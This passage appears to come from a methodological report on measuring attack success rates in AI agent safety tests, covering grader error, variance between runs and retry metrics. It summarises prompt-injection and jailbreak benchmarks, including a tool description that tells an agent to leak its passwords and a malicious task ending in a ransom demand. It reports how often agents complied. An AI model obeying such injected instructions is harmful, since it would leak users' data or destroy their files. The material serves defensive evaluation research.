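Measuring the two versions together works because a shift that affects both equally cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. Suppose the engineer measured the old prompt in the first invented session and the new prompt in the second. The old prompt gave 15%, but in the second session it would have given 18%. If the new prompt really lowers the ASR by 3 points, it also scores 15%, and the improvement disappears. Running both prompts in either session would have revealed it. (Paired designs go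 further and compare the two scenario by scenario.)

When earlier measurements can't be repeated, de la Fuente and Conmy measure the original, untrained model again in every new batch and combine results only if its score agrees with the earlier ones. Across their batches this score ranged from about 0.40 to 0.46. This check can miss a change in the grader, because the change might barely affect the measured rate for a model that misbehaves 43% of the time but double it for one that misbehaves 2% of the time.

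The provider of a commercial endpoint may also change the model or the servers behind it. Wang and colleagues published their logs so that others could repeat the analysis, but they caution that generating new answers depends on endpoints and routing that an evaluator cannot hold completely constant. They do not estimate how often such changes happen or how large they are. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the endpoint responds more slowly in heavy traffic, but it has not measured the effect. It suggests running public coding tests at several times and on several days. Running an open model on the evaluator's own machines could also help locate the cause of a change in scores. If the open model's score holds steady while the hosted model's score moves, the grader is a less likely explanation than the endpoint.

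### Noise and bias from graders

A grader that makes mistakes changes the rate, even if the agent behaves identically every time. Suppose it catches every real failure but also flags 5% of the safe trials. The observed rate is then

p + 0.05 × (1 − p),

where p is the true rate. An agent with a true rate of 15% appears to fail 19% of the time. One with a true rate of 1% appears to fail 6% of the time, six times too often. The same grader therefore distorts the results of safe agents much more than those of unsafe ones, and running the agent again only reproduces the distortion.

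de la Fuente and Conmy found an error of this kind in their own work. An earlier grader based on GPT-4.1 had flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and the excess differed between the versions of the model. If the grader had doubled every rate, the versions would at least have kept their order. Uneven errors can create a difference between two versions or hide one. The researchers switched to another grading procedure for all the murder rates they reported. Their software also withholds the overall rate if any call to the grading model fails, so a missing grade can't pass for good behaviour.

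Updating a grader can have similar effects. Liu applied different versions of the grading software for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, to the same stored attempts, so the agents' behaviour was fixed. One release, which had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, reversed the results of 77 of 800 attempts and changed the models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points. In another part of the benchmark, the software misread how four files had been recorded, and it rebuilt the simulated environment without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them without any warning.

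Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much of the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of grader. They had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, ten times each. The same five models then graded all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. If an evaluator uses n questions, m answers to each and K graders picked at random from a panel of K_tot, the variance of the average score is

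σ²_question/n + σ²_answer/(nm) + σ²_residual/(nmK) + (σ²_grader/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1).

The first term comes from differences between questions, the second from differences between answers to the same question, and the third from whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The last comes from some graders being stricter than others. It contains neither n nor m, so more questions and more answers don't reduce it. It becomes zero when every grader on the panel takes part. For the answers of GPT-5.2, the estimates give these contributions, in thousandths of a squared point:

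| Source of variance | 1 answer, 1 grader | 10 answers, 1 grader | 1 answer, 5 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| Answers | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Residual | 7.05 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Choice of grader | 339.00 | 339.00 | 0 |
| Total | 354.91 | 347.72 | 10.27 |

With one answer and one grader, the choice of grader accounted for more than 94% of the variance for all five models. Collecting ten times as many answers reduces the variance by 2%, while adding four graders reduces it by 97%. An evaluator who always uses the same grader would never see the variance between graders, because the grader's strictness shifts every run by the same amount, which metrologists call a systematic error.

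The share would probably be smaller in most agent safety tests. The panel included a small, weak model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which ranked itself joint first although the panel as a whole ranked it last. Graders can also disagree more about the quality of a conversation than about whether an agent deleted an email. A program that inspects the mailbox can have bugs, but it isn't strict or lenient in the way a model grader is. The result applies most directly to tests in which a language model judges whether behaviour was deceptive or harmful.

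A grader's strictness varies between benchmarks, so one can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of simulated therapy sessions. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the answers among the graders, which takes no more grading calls than using a single grader. In the invented grid, each of five graders would score 20 scenarios per run, and over ten runs each would score every scenario twice. With five grading calls per question on MT-Bench, a single randomly chosen grader disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time. Rotation reduced this to 20%.

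Rotating the graders removes only the average differences between them. If all five accept an agent's false claim that it ignored a hidden instruction, the ASR will be too low however the evaluator distributes the work. To find such an error, the evaluator needs a check from outside the panel, such as a sample of transcripts that people have graded.

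## How much safety and attack scores vary

In the studies that have repeated a safety test and measured both, the list of failed scenarios changes far more than the total score.

### Changing verdicts in small chat models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open chat models on 876 harmful requests. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered in text and had no tools. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a grader model classified each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict across the 20 answers.

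Those figures combine reruns with changes of temperature, which are changes of configuration. The five seeds at a single temperature are closer to plain reruns. The share of requests with more than one verdict was:

| Model | Temperature 0, 5 answers | Temperature 1, 5 answers | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
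| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is also higher because more answers give more chances for a different verdict. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, a set of five answers will include both verdicts 23% of the time, and a set of twenty will 64% of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not directly comparable.

Some of the changes came from the grader, whose output was partly random because it ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, but the grader gave mixed verdicts on 9 of them. If the grader was as inconsistent on the model's other requests, it alone would produce about 50 of the 81 changed verdicts that Larsen observed. For Llama, the grader gave mixed verdicts on just 1 of 643 requests with identical answers.

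The amount of variation also depends on the grading scale. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed verdict across the 20 settings. This falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal, so many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance.

The changes were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. By this rule, about 100 of the 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. It is less clear whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm, and the models' training probably gives them less guidance on it.

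Larsen does not report how much each model's overall refusal rate moved from seed to seed, but the other figures put a rough limit on it. For Llama at temperature 1, an average of 7.4% of the verdicts on a request differed from the most common one. The variance of a single refusal is then at most about 0.074 × 5/4 = 0.09, where the factor 5/4 corrects for having only five answers. If the requests vary independently, the refusal rate over all 876 has a standard deviation of at most

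√(0.09/876) = 0.010, or 1 percentage point.

The verdict changed for almost a quarter of the requests, but the total would barely have changed. This estimate applies to small chat models, and Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently.

### The same total from different failures

*SkillSafetyBench* tests agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files for a type of task. The attacker tampers with the skill or the files around it, while the user's request stays harmless. For the three repeated runs, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, worked through 60 cases, ten from each of six risk domains. The attacks succeeded this often:

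| Risk domain | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromised software | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted or leaked output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit trails | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The attack success rates were 42%, 42% and 48%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The first two runs had the same total, but the second had six more successful attacks in two domains and six fewer in three others. At least 12 of the 60 cases, or one in five, must therefore have changed result between those runs.

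Runs 2 and 3 resemble each other more than either resembles run 1. The differences between domain counts add up to 4 for runs 2 and 3, but 12 for run 1 against either of them. Run 1 comes from the benchmark's original evaluation and the other two are reruns, so this could be a difference between sessions. It could also be chance, and one run from the original session is not enough to tell.

A much larger test of coding agents shows the same contrast. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 programming tasks, each with a hazard. In one, a tool's description includes an instruction to attach the agent's environment settings, including passwords, to a query. After each run, a program checks whether the harm occurred. The team ran 11 models with up to five scaffolds each, 51 combinations in all, and repeated every task four times.

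They also gave each agent a harmless version of every task and counted the hazardous version only if the agent completed the harmless one in all four runs, so an agent gets no credit for safety on a task it can't do. This rule probably also removes some of the tasks with the most erratic results, so the variation across all 212 tasks may be larger than the published figures.

After this filter, 9,697 combinations of model, scaffold and task remained. In 1,771 of them, or 18%, the agent caused harm in some of the four runs but not in others. The share was about 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and 30% for Qwen3.7-Max. But each model's overall harm rate had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points between runs.

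Independent changes in single tasks are enough to explain totals this steady. Opus 4.8 had 769 eligible combinations. It caused harm once in 37 of them, twice in 25 and three times in 30. If an agent fails k of four runs, the estimated variance of one trial is k(4 − k)/12, so the number of harmful outcomes per run should have a variance of

37 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.333 + 30 × 0.25 = 25.1.

The predicted standard deviation is 5.0 outcomes, or 0.65 points of the harm rate, and the observed one was 0.64 points. Across all 11 models, the observed variance was on average 15% higher than predicted, a gap that chance easily explains. Feng and colleagues scheduled the first repetition of everything before the second, and so on, so a strong drift over time would have made the totals vary more than they did.

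The ranking of the models must have been steady as well. Their average harm rates range from 16.6% to 86.3%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6-Sol are less than a point apart, as are Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5, but all other neighbours in the ranking differ by at least 2.5 points. Even if the two models in each close pair swapped places between two runs, the rank correlation would still be 0.98.

These rates combine results from several scaffolds. Someone who tests one model with one scaffold on about 200 such tasks should expect a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the model.

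### Tests that barely changed

Some tests vary very little, even on single items. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 function-calling problems ten times at temperature 0. In each problem, the model reads a request and writes a call to a piece of software, and a program compares that call with the accepted answers. The result changed between runs on only one problem for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The standard deviation of the total score was between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

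The task probably explains much of this stability. The model writes a short, structured command and then the test ends, so an early difference can't grow over later steps. Chen and colleagues warn against applying the result to agents whose errors develop through changes in their environment. The test also measures accuracy rather than safety.

They conclude that, for tests like this, small changes to the wording of the prompt deserve more attention than further reruns. They compared four versions of each prompt that differed only in details such as spacing or an added general instruction, and report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. But this ratio divides the spread of results on single problems by the spread of a 150-problem total, which is smaller simply because it is an average. Squaring their problem-level standard deviations gives a fairer comparison,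 the share of problems whose result differs between two runs:

| Model | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording still mattered much more than rerunning for the small Llama model and somewhat more for Gemini, but not for the larger Llama. Each model's accuracy stayed within a range of about two points across the four versions, so rewording mostly changed which problems the model got wrong rather than how many.

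Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, repeated a longer agent test. They gave agents 64 software and research tasks whose instructions left out important requirements, such as never charging a customer twice. The agent could find these requirements in the project's files and records. The score is the percentage of requirements the finished work meets. The test therefore measures how carefully an agent finds out what a task requires, and it involves no attacks.

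The team ran the whole evaluation three times for two of their twelve models. The scores had standard deviations between 1.0 and 4.3 points. Leaving out requirements lowered the first-submission score by an average of 40.5 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 28.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This drop varied by less than 2 points between runs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the noise does not change their findings, which is right for effects this large but less clear for small gaps between models. With incomplete instructions, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 50.6 on its first submission and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 48.8, a gap of 1.8 points. Luna's score under the same conditions had a standard deviation of 2.7, so two runs of the same model would typically differ by more than 1.8 points.

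### Do scores settle after ten runs?

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report in *When No Benchmark Exists* that safety scores stabilize to within roughly one point after ten runs. Their tool, SimpleAudit, compares chat models in languages or fields without an established safety benchmark. One model plays the user, the tested model answers, and a third model grades the conversation. The tool then converts the grades to a 0–100 scale. They tested it with eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law.

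The researchers ran each set-up ten times, drew smaller groups from those runs, and measured how far each group's average score was from the ten-run average. For models with normal safety training, the typical distance was 8.3 points for one run and 0.9 points for nine runs.

The small distance at nine runs is a matter of arithmetic, because the ten-run average already contains those nine runs. Let m be the average of all ten and x the score of the run left out. The average of the other nine is (10m − x)/9, which differs from m by

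(m − x)/9.

If no run appears twice in a group, which fits the published figures, the distance at nine runs is always one ninth of the distance at one run (8.3/9 = 0.92), however much the scores vary, and the distance with all ten runs is zero.

The ten-run average might still differ from the average of a very large number of runs. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical distance of 8.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 points for single runs. The standard error of a ten-run average is then 11/√10, or about 3.5 points. Two separate ten-run averages of the same model would typically differ by about 4 points.

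Gautam and colleagues base their comparison of two models for a public agency on differences of 5 to 20 points, and argue that one point of noise is small relative to these. If both models are as noisy as the ones above, a difference must be nearly 10 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero, so only the larger differences would pass this test.

The tool is good at detecting large differences in safety. The team compared normal models with versions altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With the more reliable graders, a randomly chosen run of the normal model scored higher than one of the altered model at least 89% of the time, and every time for some models. The altered models' scores also varied less, with groups of three runs falling within 2 points of the ten-run average. These results don't depend on the claim about ten runs.

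Larsen's advice on sample sizes has a milder form of the same problem. For Llama at temperature 1, one answer agreed with the majority verdict of all five answers 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three answers agreed 94.8% of the time. Larsen notes that five answers agree by construction, but the rates for one and three answers are also inflated, because those answers count toward the majority they are compared with. If a model refuses a request half the time, one answer will agree with the majority of a set of five that includes it 69% of the time, but will match a new answer only 50% of the time.

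To avoid this, an evaluator can compare groups that share no runs, such as the first five of ten with the last five. For an average score, it is simpler to divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs.

### What three or four repeats can show

Much of the difference in stability between these studies comes from the length of the test:

| Study | Scenarios or tasks in each total | Runs | Standard deviation of one run's total |
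|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | 8 | 10 | about 11 points |
| *SkillSafetyBench* | 60 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 64 | 3 | 1.0–4.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 | 10 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | 622–1,013 | 4 | 0.4–1.2 |

Feng and colleagues count each task once for every scaffold. The comparison is rough because the scores measure different things, but a total over more scenarios should vary less because independent changes cancel out. The ten-run coding study also fits this pattern, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points over 500 tasks. A steady total can therefore be due to the length of the test as much as to the agent.

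For the same reason, the results for a small category within a test are much less reliable than the total. In *SkillSafetyBench*, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one in 27 of 30 categories, but each category has only two cases, so a difference of one changes its ASR by 50 points. The paper therefore treats the category results as observed patterns, not precise rankings.

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the totals follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 6 times the observed value with three runs, 0.6 to 3.7 times with four, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Three runs can therefore be enough to detect a very unstable score, but not to show that a score is steady to within a point or two.

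Repeating many configurations a few times each gives a better idea of the typical spread. Feng and colleagues have only four runs per model, but their 11 models together give the typical standard deviation to within about 30%. An evaluator with only one run of a similar agent can use that figure as a guide, as long as they don't assume that every model varies by the same amount.

A few repeats are also enough to firmly establish large effects, such as the 40-point drop for GPT-5.6-Luna. Moderate effects are harder to establish. *SkillSafetyBench* reports that safety instructions for Codex reduced successful attacks from 25 to 18 out of 60. The defended run had fewer successful attacks than any of the three undefended runs, but if the instructions had no effect, it would still have the fewest of the four about a quarter of the time. The defence may well work, but a single defended run is weak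 evidence that it does. For a different agent, the count went from 19 to 20 with a set of automatic guardrails, which is compatible with a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect.

If an agent fails a scenario once and passes it three times, and the grader is reliable, its behaviour on that scenario varies. Four passes don't establish that it is consistent, because about 12 of the 30 unreliable scenarios in the invented data would pass all four runs. About three would pass all ten if there were ten runs. The 18% of tasks with mixed results in Feng and colleagues' study is therefore a lower bound on the share of tasks where the outcome can vary.

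If a program searches for attacks that work on a particular agent, as in Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Divide and Inject*, the evaluator also has to repeat the search. A second search can produce a different attack, so the final ASR depends on randomness in both the search and the agent. Rerunning only the winning attack measures only the agent's randomness. This is still worth doing, because an attack that succeeded during the search may have succeeded by chance and may work less often when rerun.

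## Success in one attempt, in at least one, and in every one

Suppose two laboratories run the invented test on the same agent. One tries each scenario once and reports an ASR of 15%. The other tries each scenario ten times, counts it as failed if the attack worked at least once, and reports 37%. Both figures are correct, and the agent behaved the same way in both laboratories. But their average, 26%, doesn't estimate anything. To combine their runs, the laboratories must first choose an estimand, the exact quantity they want to know.

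### Three rates from one grid

If the agent fails a scenario with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then in k attempts it fails

- at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,
- every time with probability pᵏ.

Averaging p over the scenarios gives the mean single-attempt rate. Averaging the other two expressions gives what coding researchers call pass@k and pass^k, where a "pass" is a solved task. Security researchers often write ASR@k for the rate at which at least one of k attack attempts succeeds.

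In the invented data, the single-attempt rate is 15%. For k = 10, the other two rates are

at least one in ten: (30 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) + 10 × (1 − 0.1¹⁰)) / 100 = (26.8 + 10.0) / 100 = 36.8%

all ten: (30 × 0.2¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9¹⁰) / 100 = (0.0 + 3.5) / 100 = 3.5%

The 30 unreliable scenarios account for less than half of the single-attempt rate, almost three quarters of the at-least-one rate, and practically none of the all-ten rate.

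Both pass@k and pass^k depend on which outcome counts as a success. If a pass means that the agent stayed safe, its pass^10 is 100 − 36.8 = 63.2% and its pass@10 is 96.5%. A high pass@k in this sense is very weak evidence of safety, because the agent needs only one safe run in k to pass.

An evaluator knows only that the agent failed c times in m runs, and substituting c/m for p in the formulas gives the wrong answer on average. For a scenario with p = 0.2, the true chance of at least one failure in five attempts is 67%, but estimates made this way from ten runs average only 59%. This happens because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

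Bjarnason and colleagues use estimators that avoid this bias:

at least one: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

all k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or 0 if b is larger than a. Ten runs contain C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five. Scenario 63 failed in two runs, so C(8, 5) = 56 of those groups contain no failure, and the estimated probability of at least one failure in five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Scenario 71 has the same true probability but happened not to fail in any run, so its estimate is 0%. The estimates for single scenarios are rough, but they are right on average because every group of five runs is a fair sample of five attempts.

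When k equals m, there is only one group, so the estimators reduce to the share of rows in the grid with at least one failure and the share with only failures. When k is larger than m, the estimators don't work, so ten runs can't give an unbiased estimate of what happens in a hundred attempts.

### Unequal scenarios

In January 2025, CAISI published a test of how much retrying helps an attacker. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

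If every attack had worked with probability 0.57 on each attempt, the chance of all 25 attempts failing would have been 0.43²⁵, or less than one in a billion, and the success rate would have risen to almost 100%. The attacks must therefore have differed greatly in how often they worked. For example, if a fifth of them never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time, the success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25. CAISI's results for the separate tasks do differ widely, with some far above the average and file theft well below it.

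The same thing happens in coding. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. For a given single-attempt rate, differences in success probability between scenarios always lower the rate of at least one success in k attempts and raise the rate of success in all k.

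Assuming a common probability can cause a small error over a few attempts and a large one over many. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A common probability of 4.7% predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred, so checking the formula only at ten attempts would have given little warning of the larger error.

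### How system cards report retries

A developer describes a model's tests and risks at release in a system card. In VentureBeat's comparison of cards from spring 2026, Anthropic reported attack success for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5. Google had published no results for hidden-instruction attacks on its Gemini 3 models.

Measured success rates can rise sharply when more attempts are allowed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of 28 scenarios built around irreversible actions such as stealing or destroying data. The success rate for Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt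 and 2.0% with 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attack attempts at each. With extended reasoning on, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in the same scenario, where the attack worked 7.5% of the time. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any scenario, about nine of the 14 would have been broken at least once.

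The last column below shows what each test would have found if every scenario had the same probability of failure:

| Test | Attempts | Success in one attempt | At least one success | Same, with a common probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 10 | 15% | 37% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 34% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
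| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 7% | 66% |

The share of successful attempts and the share of broken scenarios can rank two configurations in opposite orders. In the same 14 computer-use scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with extended reasoning and 6.21% without it, but the attacker broke seven scenarios with reasoning and nine without. In a coding test of Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with an added filter for hidden instructions, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but a developer who published only one measure could describe the filter as slightly helpful or slightly harmful, depending on which they chose.

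Two figures with the same name, model and k may still not be comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts as 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. Since then, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and several hundred attacks, and some requests now went to an older model when a safety filter blocked the newer one, so the increase does not suggest that Opus 5 had become less safe.

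Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The counts in the card's breakdown of attempts add up to five successes in 7,124. Both rates come from those five successes, so the 15-attempt rate is not more reliable just because it is larger.

### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published comparisons of ASRs often don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They write mainly about jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a chat model to comply with a harmful request. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

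1. Someone who finds that attack T succeeded 65% of the time and attack C 40% usually wants to conclude that T is the better attack. The numbers alone only describe the attempts that took place.
2. The conclusion covers other attempts as well, so it is really about two estimands, and the ASRs are only estimates of them.
3. An estimand depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers have, the conditions they work under, and how the results of several attempts become one verdict for each goal.
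4. The ASRs support the conclusion if the two estimands are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each ASR measures its own estimand accurately, which is measurement validity.
5. Well-known comparisons fail one or both of these conditions.

The first four steps are hard to dispute. In medicine, it would be misleading to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, and a larger trial wouldn't make the comparison fair. The fifth step is an empirical claim supported by a handful of influential jailbreak studies. They show that the problem occurs in work other researchers rely on, but not how common it is.

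Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on the chat model Llama 2 13B. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the harmful request, while Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples many answers under different settings. Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

GCG got one answer per request. Generation Exploitation got eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings it produces during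 its search.

They then checked whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. For two Llama 2 models, they sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

These findings fit together because temperature changed how much success rates varied between requests, but not their average. At higher temperatures, many requests with high success rates succeeded less often, and many that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance. Suppose one request's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while those of 20 others rise from 0 to 0.02. The average doesn't change, but in 49 attempts the attacker still almost certainly succeeds with the first request and now has a 63% chance with each of the others.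 An evaluator who compared the two temperatures by their single-attempt rates would call them equally safe, even though an attacker who can retry would probably succeed with more requests at the higher one.

Simple repetition may also explain much of the success of more elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts, but gave their baseline, the plain request, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, at temperature 2, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 83%. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the 5-point gap means little.

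The 83% doesn't measure danger either, because some of the requests were as mild as asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of ten requests about political activities. Retries also magnify grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of safe trials, it has a 40% chance of flagging a perfectly safe scenario at least once in ten runs.

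Many papers don't state clearly which rate they computed, and the same name can refer to different rates. For example, "Top-1" sometimes means the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, and sometimes the success rate of the single best attack over all goals. If one attack works only on half the goals and a second works only on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

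### Choosing the rate

The single-attempt rate is the natural measure for a user who meets a given attack once. It should weight scenarios by how often users meet them. If the ten most dangerous scenarios in the invented data made up 1% of real attacks instead of 10%, and the others kept their relative proportions, the rate would be 7.5% instead of 15%.

The single-attempt rate also suits the case where an attacker sends the same email to a thousand people. If the email works one time in five, about 200 assistants will obey it. The at-least-one rate is practically 100%, but it doesn't distinguish 200 victims from one. It becomes the right measure if all thousand people work for one company and the attacker can get in through any one of them.

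ASR@k is the appropriate metric when an attacker can retry against the same target, and k should reflect how many attempts the attacker can realistically make. CAISI recommends testing with multiple attempts in such cases, since an attacker who can retry easily is more likely to succeed eventually. Anthropic notes that its own tests favor the attacker in this respect, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection in practice.

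A simple model shows how much detection matters. Suppose an attack works with probability p, each failed attempt exposes the attacker with probability d, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. The attacker then succeeds with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and an attacker keeps trying until one succeeds or a failure is detected, the attacker's chance of success is 71% when one failure in ten is detected and 33% when half are. Without detection it would be 100%. Monitoring can therefore reduce the risk considerably even if the agent itself is no better at resisting attacks.

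Attackers also rarely send the same text again and again. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 0.5% of the attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, at least once. They made about 12,000 attempts against this model, more than 300 per scenario, not counting duplicate texts. The 35% therefore came from a long search through different attacks, and nobody fixed k in advance. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, so an attacker who has found a working text has a much higher chance of success than 0.5%.

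For an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a file, a later safe run doesn't undo the damage. Whether the single-attempt failure rate is still a good measure of risk depends on how the damage adds up. If a hijacked agent sends one wrong payment per failure, the expected loss is that rate times the number of exposures times the size of a payment. If it leaks a master password, the first failure does nearly all the harm, so the evaluator should estimate the probability of at least one failure. With a failure probability of 0.001 per exposure and 1,000 exposures, that probability is 63%.

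The number of exposures in real use is usually far larger than the number of test runs, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. In the invented data, the attacker would break 40% of the scenarios in 100 attempts. Putting each scenario's c/m from ten runs into the formula gives about 37%, because this treats the scenarios that never failed as perfectly safe. Assuming one common probability gives almost 100%. The true figure lies between these estimates, but the range is too wide to be very useful.

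More runs of the same attacks would narrow the range but wouldn't cover attacks that nobody has tried. For this reason the software developer Willison (2026) advises against deploying an agent where a hidden instruction could do irreversible damage, even after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed.

The choice of rate also affects how much two sessions seem to disagree. In the second invented session, the single-attempt failure rate is 3 points higher than in the first. The rate of at least one failure in ten attempts rises only from 36.8% to 39.2%, because most of the unreliable scenarios had already failed at least once, and the rate of failure in all ten stays at 3.5%. A laboratory that records the number of failures for each scenario can calculate all three rates later. The single-attempt rate can't be calculated from only the share of scenarios that failed at least once in ten runs,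 and one run per scenario isn't enough to calculate either of the other two rates.

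## What is lost when all runs are added together

Naive pooling, which adds up all the trials and treats them as independent draws, gave a failure rate of 15% with a standard error of 1.13 percentage points for the 1,000 trials in the invented grid.

The 15% figure is correct. Because every scenario has ten trials, it equals both the average failure rate across the ten runs and the average across the hundred scenarios. But the standard error would be 1.13 points for any grid with 150 failures, whether the agent failed the same 15 scenarios in every run or failed every scenario occasionally.

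### Splitting the variance of a trial

Suppose we pick one of the hundred scenarios at random and run the agent on it once. Let pᵢ be the probability of failure in scenario i, and p the average over all scenarios. The result is 1 with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). This has two parts:

- between scenarios: mean of (pᵢ − p)² = mean of pᵢ² − p²
- within scenarios: mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p − mean of pᵢ²

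When we add the two parts, the mean of pᵢ² cancels, leaving p − p² = p(1 − p). The binomial formula therefore always includes both parts but doesn't show how large each one is.

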